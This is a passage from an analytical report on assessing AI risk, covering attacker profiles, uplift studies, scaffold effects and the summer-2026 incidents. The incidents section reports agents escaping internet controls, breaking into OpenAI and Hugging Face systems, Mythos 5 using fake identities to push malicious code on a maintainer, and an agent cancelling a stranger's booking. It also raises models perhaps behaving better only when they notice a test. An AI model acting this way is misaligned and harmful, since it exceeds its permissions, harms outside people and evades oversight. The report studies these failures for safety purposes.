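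4. They look for causes. Perhaps the manager acts too late because the logs arrive only the next morning.

This analysis doesn't require a score for the model's ability, and it can find faults that no test of the model would reveal. It also takes fairly little labor. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, not AI.

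However, the analysis depends on the diagram being complete, and a capable agent may find connections that nobody drew. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model tests, or to check them for gaps.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents being tested for hacking ability acted against outside people and organisations. The cases show how much of the danger came from the system and how much from the model.

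The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one of the tests in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network, over 122 runs. They deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the real internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

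In July, during OpenAI's own tests, its agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which a configuration error had connected Claude models to the internet although their instructions said they were offline.

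Much of the blame falls on the systems the models ran in. OpenAI's test environment lacked the protections that surround its products. When OpenAI later ran the same evaluation with a product's scaffold and instructions, it measured the hundredfold drop that Gertler and colleagues cite. OpenAI also wasn't using its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

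The tasks themselves made the agents more likely to cheat. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Staff also missed warnings. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. STPA's third stage covers this kind of failure, in which a stop command comes too late or not at all. The technical report also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that no one would see by assessing each weakness separately, which is the same argument that safety engineers make about components.

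Mylius's 2025 worked example listed an agent opening unauthorised communication channels as a hazard, and OpenAI's agents did this the following year. The list of hazards came from an existing threat model, so identifying this one can't be credited to STPA alone.

The models differed too. AISI's counts were as follows, with the last row obtained by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
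|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Errors in the prompt also made the task look impossible in some runs. A replay gives a cleaner comparison. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from a fixed point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Changing only the model therefore changed the rate at least sixfold. OpenAI's hundredfold figure came from changing the system around the model. Neither effect is small, but the two experiments measured different behaviour in different models, so they cannot settle whether the model or the system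 around it matters more.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, compare two of Anthropic's incidents. An older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Lu and Bengio sort the failures behind the summer's incidents into ten types, placing two mainly in the model, five mainly in the system and three in both.

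Missing context cannot explain what Mythos 5 did. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in AISI's follow-up experiments, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about users who withhold facts from a model, but Mythos 5 had the facts, so better training might have prevented the attack without any change to the system.

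A test of capability alone would not have predicted the difference either. Mythos 5 differed partly in its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, which assessors have to measure separately from what it can do. Propensity is hard to measure. Some newer models behaved better in the same scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models had noticed they were in a test. Newer models also don't reliably behave better. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

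The incidents also raise the question of what counts as deployment. An assessor who examined only ChatGPT, with its safeguards on, would have missed the danger in OpenAI's test environment. Supporters of the system view can fairly answer that the test environment was a system too, and that somebody should have assessed it. It was an unusually risky system, because measuring the most a model can do means removing its safeguards and giving it plenty of time and tools.

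Ordinary products can also cause harm. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking service and cancelled the place of the person at the front of the queue, but could not restore it.

The corrections involve both the system and the model. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. OpenAI has isolated its test machines more strictly and is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It also requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement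 learning. This monitoring is part of the system, but the model's capability determines when it is required.

### Deployments that the assessor cannot see

The main objection to assessing the deployed system is that examining one deployment reveals little about the others. A hospital can check its own use of a model thoroughly and still learn nothing about a fraud gang that uses the same weights. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, because their developers can neither recall nor monitor the copies. A company that hosts a closed model can at least examine an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, although in 2024 they found little public evidence of how well it worked.

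Supporters of assessing the deployed system can answer that nobody has to see every deployment if defences are placed where attacks arrive. A scanner can stop a phishing email whichever model wrote it. The maintainer who rejected Mythos 5's code did not need to know about the model's weights or scaffold. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. Lu and Bengio accept that no single organisation or country can observe enough systems to identify every new risk, and propose that countries collect evidence from deployments in a common form and combine it.

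This answer is convincing for attacks that have to pass a well-guarded point, such as a mail server, but less so where the defence depends on people staying alert. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, and think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it. Reporting by hosts also doesn't cover people who run the weights on a private machine.

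Defenders also need time to prepare, so they need to know in advance what attackers will be able to do. They can learn this only from tests of what models can do at their best, whoever runs the tests.

The system view is hardest to apply to the decision to publish a model's weights, because there are no deployments to assess at that point and a mistake is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the developer compare open and closed release for each type of misuse, using evidence of marginal risk. To do this, the developer has to estimate who will use the weights, with what skill and equipment, and against which defences.

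## The case for assessing a model against named attackers, with a safety margin

A third group would begin every assessment, not only those for decisions about publishing weights, by estimating who the likely attackers are. They would then test the model as the strongest relevant attacker could use it, and leave a safety margin.

O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, took a middle position of this kind in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, published in May 2024 in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI law and policy. O'Keefe agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on several points but thought they were wrong to make a general rule of them. Choosing between safety measures in the model and measures in the system or its setting takes skill and care, O'Keefe argued, and blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful.

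An older test suggests that how to decide in a given case depends on the attacker. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research group FAR.AI, compared several models' knowledge of weapons-relevant chemistry with how often they complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's own service, as long as nobody obtained the weights. Refusals protect against an attacker who only has an account, but an attacker with the weights can train them away, so only the model's knowledge matters in that case.

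### Describing the attacker

A "named" attacker here means a type of attacker rather than a particular person. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that nobody can interpret a test result without knowing which attacker the testers had in mind. Of the twelve developers whose safety policies Zhang surveyed, Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions, a malicious person at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and some described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose model weights anyone can download, have published very little on the subject.

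Zhang proposes a profile with six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. Testers would fill in the profile before the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Keeping the attributes separate helps describe unusual attackers, such as a small extremist cell that has little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience.

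The money tiers, which are divided at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, are based on what real attackers spent. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 at 2026 prices. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Assessors can use such figures to set a limit on the attacker's spending, which the capability view lacked. The limit is still hard to choose, because the cult spent more than a thousand times as much as almost any of the European plotters. A limit based on the typical terrorist would not cover another group with that much money.

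Testers have to turn each attacker profile into test conditions. The AI Security Institute uses its elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different kinds of malicious actor. It distinguishes attackers by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in writing prompts and judging answers, and their access to computing power for methods that need a lot of it, such as having several copies of a model work together. Testers can therefore run one model with plain prompts, then with tools, then in an elaborate scaffold, and match each result to the attackers who could have produced it.

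Zhang points out that even the number of attempts depends on the attacker. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can make five attempts has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can make a hundred has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance. Whether the 87% figure is relevant depends on the task, because an attacker who is caught after one failure can't make the remaining attempts.

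### When a test team can stand in for an attacker

When the attacker is specified, testers may be able to establish more than a lower bound on what that attacker could do with the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes what it calls human-bounding elicitation, in which the developer has a test team stand in for the attacker. If the team is at least as dangerous as the people it replaces, its best result is an upper bound on what they could achieve.

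In the notation used earlier, let S(a) be all the scaffolds, tools and alterations that attacker a could find and afford, and let T be the team's best result. Then T is an upper bound for that attacker if

T ≥ max H(m, s), taken over every s in S(a).

Nobody can observe the right-hand side before an attack, so the developer has to argue for the inequality from other facts. The argument needs at least these assumptions:

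- The team has as much skill, labour, money and time as the attackers it represents.
- It has the same access to the model, or better. A team that works through a filtered chat page cannot stand in for a thief with the weights.
- The test tasks are at least as easy for the model as the real ones, so that failure in the test implies failure outside it.
- The model, the available tools and the published techniques stay the same after the test.

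There is also the possibility that a model underperforms however hard the team tries, which is a problem for every kind of capability test.

Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors that represents lone-wolf terrorists. It probably has more people than all of those terrorists together, and each member is probably more skilled. The comparison with the whole pool matters because many weak attackers can find something that a few strong testers miss. Suppose each of ten experts has a 20% chance of discovering a particular trick. Their chance of finding it between them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A thousand amateurs with a 0.5% chance each would find it with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. (This assumes that they search independently, which people who read the same forums do not.)

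The weakest of the four assumptions is that nothing changes. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a team to represent the entire machine learning research community, whose scaffolds and training methods keep improving. But it argues that lone wolves depend on what that community publishes, which the test team can also read. The developer can then repeat the test as methods advance. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's own servers, because once they are public, the developer can only warn people about what a new test finds.

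### Measuring uplift

A team that succeeds with a model might have succeeded without it. To separate the two, researchers run uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with the model and without. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want such studies to become a standard part of safety testing. They ask for at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. The condition with the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or simply passed on its output. The uplift ratio is

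U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If people without the model cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a small study can produce this result by chance. If none of 20 people in the control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

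*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights that defined its attacker in advance. The researchers recruited non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For the chemical, biological and radiological plans, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. Each received a target and an invented attacker's life history and motives. One group planned with only the internet, another had the model being tested from the start, and a third worked without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

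Some plans written with the model's help contained instructions that specialists rated as equal to an expert's. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological field. Testing only the quality of the model's instructions would have given a more alarming result. However, no group spent a second day revising with only the internet, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from the extra day.

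Uplift also depends on whether participants work on a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on computers, and AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio. As a ratio of success rates, U is about 3.4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory on the core steps of producing a virus. Of the 77 novices with AI models, 4 completed the steps, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. That gives a U of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, the step where most people in both groups succeeded.

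How reassuring is the laboratory result? Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as U = 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a fraction p₀ succeeds without the model and p₁ with it, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 13 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

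With p₀ = 5% and p₁ = 25%, this gives about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would take about 715 per group. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make these novices five times as successful, but it is no evidence against a doubling. It also did not test stronger models or people with laboratory experience.

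Most earlier studies were smaller. In the table that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, a RAND study of attack planning had 15 teams and found a ratio of 0.94, and OpenAI's had 25 people per condition and found 1.15. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one study of bioweapons acquisition plans and 1.5 in another, so whether it crossed a threshold of 2 would depend on the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, lists further problems. Search engines now include AI answers, so the control group is rarely free of AI. Participants can also consult a chatbot after hours or talk to one another, and their effort depends on what the study pays them.

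Not everyone thinks larger trials are the solution. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That seems right for designing safeguards. But publishing a model's weights is a yes-or-no decision, and a developer can't tell from a detailed description whether the model has crossed its threshold.

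### One model, three attackers

Suppose a developer offers a closed model and worries about criminals who break into a company's network and lock its files. The developer tests the model for three attackers on simulated networks. The first six rows of the table use Zhang's attributes. Zhang writes mainly about open-weight models, so the assessor has to add a seventh row for access when the model is closed. The success rates in the table are invented.

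| | Novice with a chat account | Skilled group with a rented server | State holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts | Builds tools and workflows around the model | Alters the weights |
| Knowledge of hacking | Knows some concepts | Works independently | Complete mastery |
| Organisation | One person | About eight people | More than 100 staff |
| Infrastructure | A laptop | A commercial server | Its own data centres |
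| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | One week to one month | One to six months | More than six months |
| Access to the model | Chat page with filters | Paid service, called from the group's own scaffold | A stolen copy without filters |
| Success without the model | 0% | 30% | 90% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 55% | 92% |

Suppose the developer requires stronger protection when a model adds 20 percentage points to an attacker's success rate, and keeps a safety margin by acting at 10. The chat account passes because it adds only 3 points. The paid service fails because it adds 25, and the developer might respond by checking who the customers are and monitoring their hacking-related work. The state succeeds most often, but the model adds only 2 points, so the theft would change little for this harm.

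CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) explains this pattern with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a given actor. Each actor's expertise, money, materials and staff provide some rungs of the ladder, and the model supplies some of the missing ones. A state that wants to extort money from a company is missing hardly any. If the developer assessed an attack on a country's power grid instead, the gate would be much higher, and a state might be the only attacker that could reach it with the model's help, which would be a reason to guard the weights closely.

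Which attacker ranks highest also depends on the measure. The uplift ratio is highest for the novice, for whom it is infinite, the gain in percentage points is highest for the group, and the raw success rate is highest for the state. None of these measures accounts for the number of attackers. If each attacker made one attempt, a 3-point gain for 10,000 novices would mean 300 additional break-ins, while a 25-point gain for 50 skilled groups would mean about 12. Testing for the strongest relevant attacker is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but that attacker doesn't always account for most of the added risk.

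Real figures for the last column would be hard to get, because a developer can recruit novices and hire professional hackers but cannot run a trial with a state weapons programme. Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. For such attackers, an assessment relies on expert opinion whether or not it uses an attacker profile.

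### Setting the margin

The 10-point margin in the example is arbitrary, and the literature offers little to replace it. Redwood Research mentions a safety margin for imprecise elicitation but gives no number. The margin has to cover random error in the test, how far the team falls short of the attacker, and whatever the attacker gains before the next test.

The last of these is the easiest to calculate, because it amounts to a larger budget. If the cost of getting a given result from the model halves every h months, and the developer will test again after t months, the team should spend

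test budget = attacker's budget × 2^(t/h).

Suppose, for illustration, that costs halve every six months. A developer that repeats its tests twice a year should then spend $20,000 to assess a model against a group with $10,000. If the developer publishes the weights, the result has to hold for much longer. Over five years costs would halve ten times, so the developer should test as if the group had about $10 million (2¹⁰ × $10,000), which is where Zhang's top tier begins. Over a long enough period, assessing an open-weight model against a small gang becomes nearly the same as assessing its underlying capability.

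The period may not need to be so long, because the model stops adding much risk once somebody else publishes a better one. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a developer just ahead of the open competition might need a factor of 2 or 4. However, the problem of the moving baseline returns if every developer justifies its own release by expecting someone else to publish a better model soon.

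Testers could base part of the margin on measurement. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments are promising for forecasting, since what a model does today in an expensive set-up may indicate what it will do later in cheaper ones. Zhang also cites the institute's finding that AI agents succeed more often at hacking tasks when they can use more tokens, and that earlier tests with small token limits underestimated attackers. If a team runs the same test at one, two and four times the attacker's budget, the rise in the score gives a first estimate of next year's gain, though it leaves out the effect of techniques not yet invented.

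Supporters of the capability view will object that no curve of score against budget would have predicted how much step-by-step prompting improved GPT-3. Those who would assess the deployed system can object that a wide margin restricts thousands of legitimate users because of a guess. Both objections are fair, but a developer that assesses capability alone also has to guess how much future enhancements will add, and one that relies on outside defences has to guess how quickly defenders will adapt. An explicit margin at least gives critics a number to dispute, though developers seldom publish enough to make that possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 75% on this point to a framework that promises to match its elicitation to attackers' resources, but noted that the framework should say more about those resources.

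### Attackers who do not fit a profile

Profiles also assume that attackers have only the capabilities of their own tier. A novice cannot build a scaffold or remove a model's refusals, but can download a scaffold and an altered copy of an open-weight model, both prepared by someone more skilled. The novice's own technical skill then matters little, so the assessor has to test with whatever novices are likely to find or buy. The developer of a closed model has more control, because it can block a popular attack tool from its service.

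Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about context also applies here, because a profile describes only the attacker. The skilled group in the example might succeed against nearly every clinic that runs outdated software and fail against nearly every bank. The testers' choice of simulated network could change the 55% as much as a better model would. CSIS therefore wants an evaluation to state which human interventions and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability would also help defenders.

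The incidents of summer 2026 had no human attacker. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, and an assessment built around novices, gangs and states would not have covered this case. CSIS allows for it when it asks what a model can enable an actor, "or, in some cases, itself", to accomplish. An assessor could add the developer's own test environment to the table as an attacker with expert skill, a large computing budget and unfiltered access to the model. The success rate without the model would be hard to fill in, because without the model there is no attacker.

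## How much scaffolds and tools change what a model can do

All three positions require an estimate of how much a model's results depend on its scaffold. The compute-equivalent gains of 2023 could not provide one for agents, so researchers have since measured this more directly, by giving one model the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and comparing the scores. The differences range from less than one percentage point to more than seventy.

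### The first tool and the better scaffold

A change of scaffold can give a model a tool that it lacked, or it can reorganise how a model that already has tools plans, remembers and checks its work. If test scores stand in for harm, the notation used earlier separates the two effects:

H(m, best scaffold) − H(m, no tools) = [H(m, simple loop) − H(m, no tools)] + [H(m, best scaffold) − H(m, simple loop)],

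where the simple loop offers a command line and little else. The left-hand bracket is the value of having a tool at all, and the right-hand bracket is the value of a better scaffold.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better scaffold helps on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program by studying how the original behaves. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 out of 100 in mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line scaffold, and 52.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. A model with no tools could not run the original program, so it would presumably score close to zero. On that assumption, a 100-line scaffold is enough to get more than four-fifths of the Claude Code score, and everything else in Claude Code adds the rest. Going from no tools to some matters less on questions that a model can attempt unaided, such as those in HLE-Full, where tools raised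 Kimi K3's score by 12.5 points.

Hu and colleagues added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent to find out which ones help. For Qwen3.7-Max, separate tools for finding, reading and editing files added 4.6 points. Sub-agents (extra copies of the model with their own instructions) added 5.9 points when their jobs suited the task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the score. Compressing the agent's history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because this discarded details that the model still needed. All the components together added 7.4 points, which brought the extended mini-SWE-agent within about two points of Claude Code. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro followed much the same pattern.

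Nearly all the comparisons below give tools to both sides, so they measure only the value of a better scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of agents, note that many of the scaffolds in their data would show far larger gains over a baseline without tools.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in several scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether the coding products that AI companies put a lot of work into get more out of a model than a tester's generic scaffold does. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several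 actions and rate them before each step.

METR then resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so METR's scaffold usually did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token allowance in case it needed more, but the result barely changed.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the products, because they normally work with a human user and METR's tasks have none. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR also thinks that small changes to its version of Claude Code could have produced moderately better results. A tie in resampling does not prove that two scaffolds are equally good, since the test could have missed a modest difference.

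Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, reports a very different result for the same model and product. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold of Kapoor's team, and 78% in Claude Code. The team then corrected errors in its grading, which raised the 78% to 95%, a gain almost half as large as the one from changing the scaffold.

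Different baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Both comparisons tested Claude Code against another scaffold, but Opus 4.5 already worked well in the one METR used. Kapoor's team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which fits either explanation. Tuning alone would not as easily explain why Claude Code only tied with METR's scaffold.

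Two other results for Opus 4.5 fall in between. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite scores of 52.1% and 57.8% in two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs. The better scaffold therefore raised this one model's score by roughly 0, 6, 10 or 36 points, depending on the comparison, and quoting only one of these figures can make scaffolds look irrelevant or decisive.

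### Stronger models and harder tasks

The results of Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did not support its preregistered prediction that stronger models would need less help from scaffolds. If the prediction had held, testers could have worried less about scaffolds as models improved. Starace tested three Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 on 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. GAIA questions are meant for a general assistant and require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The three scaffolds were ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before carrying anything out.

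The gap between scaffolds was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed the score on those questions by only 6 points. As predicted, the gap on easier questions was smaller for stronger Claude models, falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On harder questions, it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

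There are three reasons to be careful with the 28 points:

- The tools were unequal. ReAct came with a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Those two shared the same tools, and Starace's regression gives them similar advantages over ReAct for Opus, so a comparison with equal tools might have found a much smaller gap.
- Starace turned the models' reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace what that mode would have done.
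- A software fault spoiled many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The 28 points leave those runs out. Counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14.

Starace notes that Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported a gap of similar size. In their results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. Elicitation covers more than the scaffold, so this 29-point gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone either.

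Whether the gap between scaffolds shrinks as models improve seems to depend on the type of task. Hu and colleagues ran ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a more elaborate open-source coding agent. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest, and the strongest DeepSeek model scored almost the same in both (33.7% and 34.3%). On ProgramBench and another set of open-ended programming tasks, however, only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that software repair follows a fairly fixed routine that developers may also have trained their models to follow, while open-ended work leaves more for a scaffold to organise and requires a model capable enough to use one. A long attack on an unfamiliar network is probably more like the open-ended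 work, so shrinking gaps on repair benchmarks offer risk assessors little reassurance.

### The fit between model and scaffold

Some of the largest gaps come from pairing a model with a scaffold that suits it badly. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of four open-weight models and four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the models. SWE-bench-45 tests software repair, LOCA-Bench tests planning over long stretches of text, and ClawMark simulates work lasting several days.

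| Scaffold | MiniMax M3, SWE-bench-45 | Kimi K2.7, SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench | Kimi K2.7, LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3, ClawMark | Kimi K2.7, ClawMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 15.6 | 24.0 | 8.3 | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| OpenCode | 62.8 | 48.9 | 21.0 | 27.7 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| Pi | 52.2 | 42.2 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
| Codex | 30.6 | 10.6 | 87.0 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 12.0 |

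For both models, Codex was the worst scaffold for software repairs and the best for LOCA-Bench. MiniMax M3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on LOCA-Bench when both ran in Codex. On ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 did well in two scaffolds and very badly in the other two.

Kimi's low-scoring ClawMark runs showed no obvious sign of failure. In Codex, every attempt ended normally and left something to grade. Zhang and colleagues found that in 40.5% of its attempts in Pi, Kimi planned an action in its reasoning but never took it. Those attempts scored only slightly worse than the others, so this can't be the main cause of the low scores. A tester who picked one of the four scaffolds at random would have had an even chance of recording 12 for a model that could score 70. Picking two at random and keeping the better result would have cut that chance to one in six.

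Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its fit with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and no scaffold was best throughout. Scaffolds usually differed more in how often the model produced an answer than in how good its answers were on questions answered under each scaffold. Some low scores therefore reflect missing answers rather than a lack of ability, and a user may be able to fix this by switching scaffolds. In software engineering, the scaffold can matter about as much as the model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark where scores varied by 27.4 points with the choice of scaffold and 29.4 with the choice of model.

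In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) worked out how scaffolds and tools affect the reliability of rankings. They rate reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that repeating the evaluation under new conditions would produce the same ranking. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

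Adding tasks to the test hardly helps. Let M be the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, F the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds, and n the number of scaffolds tried. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + F/n).

If F is half of M, testing with one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.67 however long the test is, and testing with four gives 0.89. In the data that Hardy and colleagues used, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1. Their estimates of F are rough because the main leaderboard they analysed had only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. An assessor concerned with the worst case wants to know how the best pairing of model and scaffold performs, rather than the average, but will also have tried only a few pairings.

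### Scores and costs

Two scaffolds can produce similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 tasks, most of those differences could be due to chance. But Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

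Each of OpenCode's steps contained more text, though it did not take many more steps. Some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds largely the same standing instructions, including a shared guide to tasks such as debugging. That made the comparison cleaner, but it removed one way scaffolds normally differ and may have brought the scores closer together.

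Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 comparison, Opus 4.5 used 3.9 million input tokens in the scaffold where it scored higher and 256.9 million in the other.

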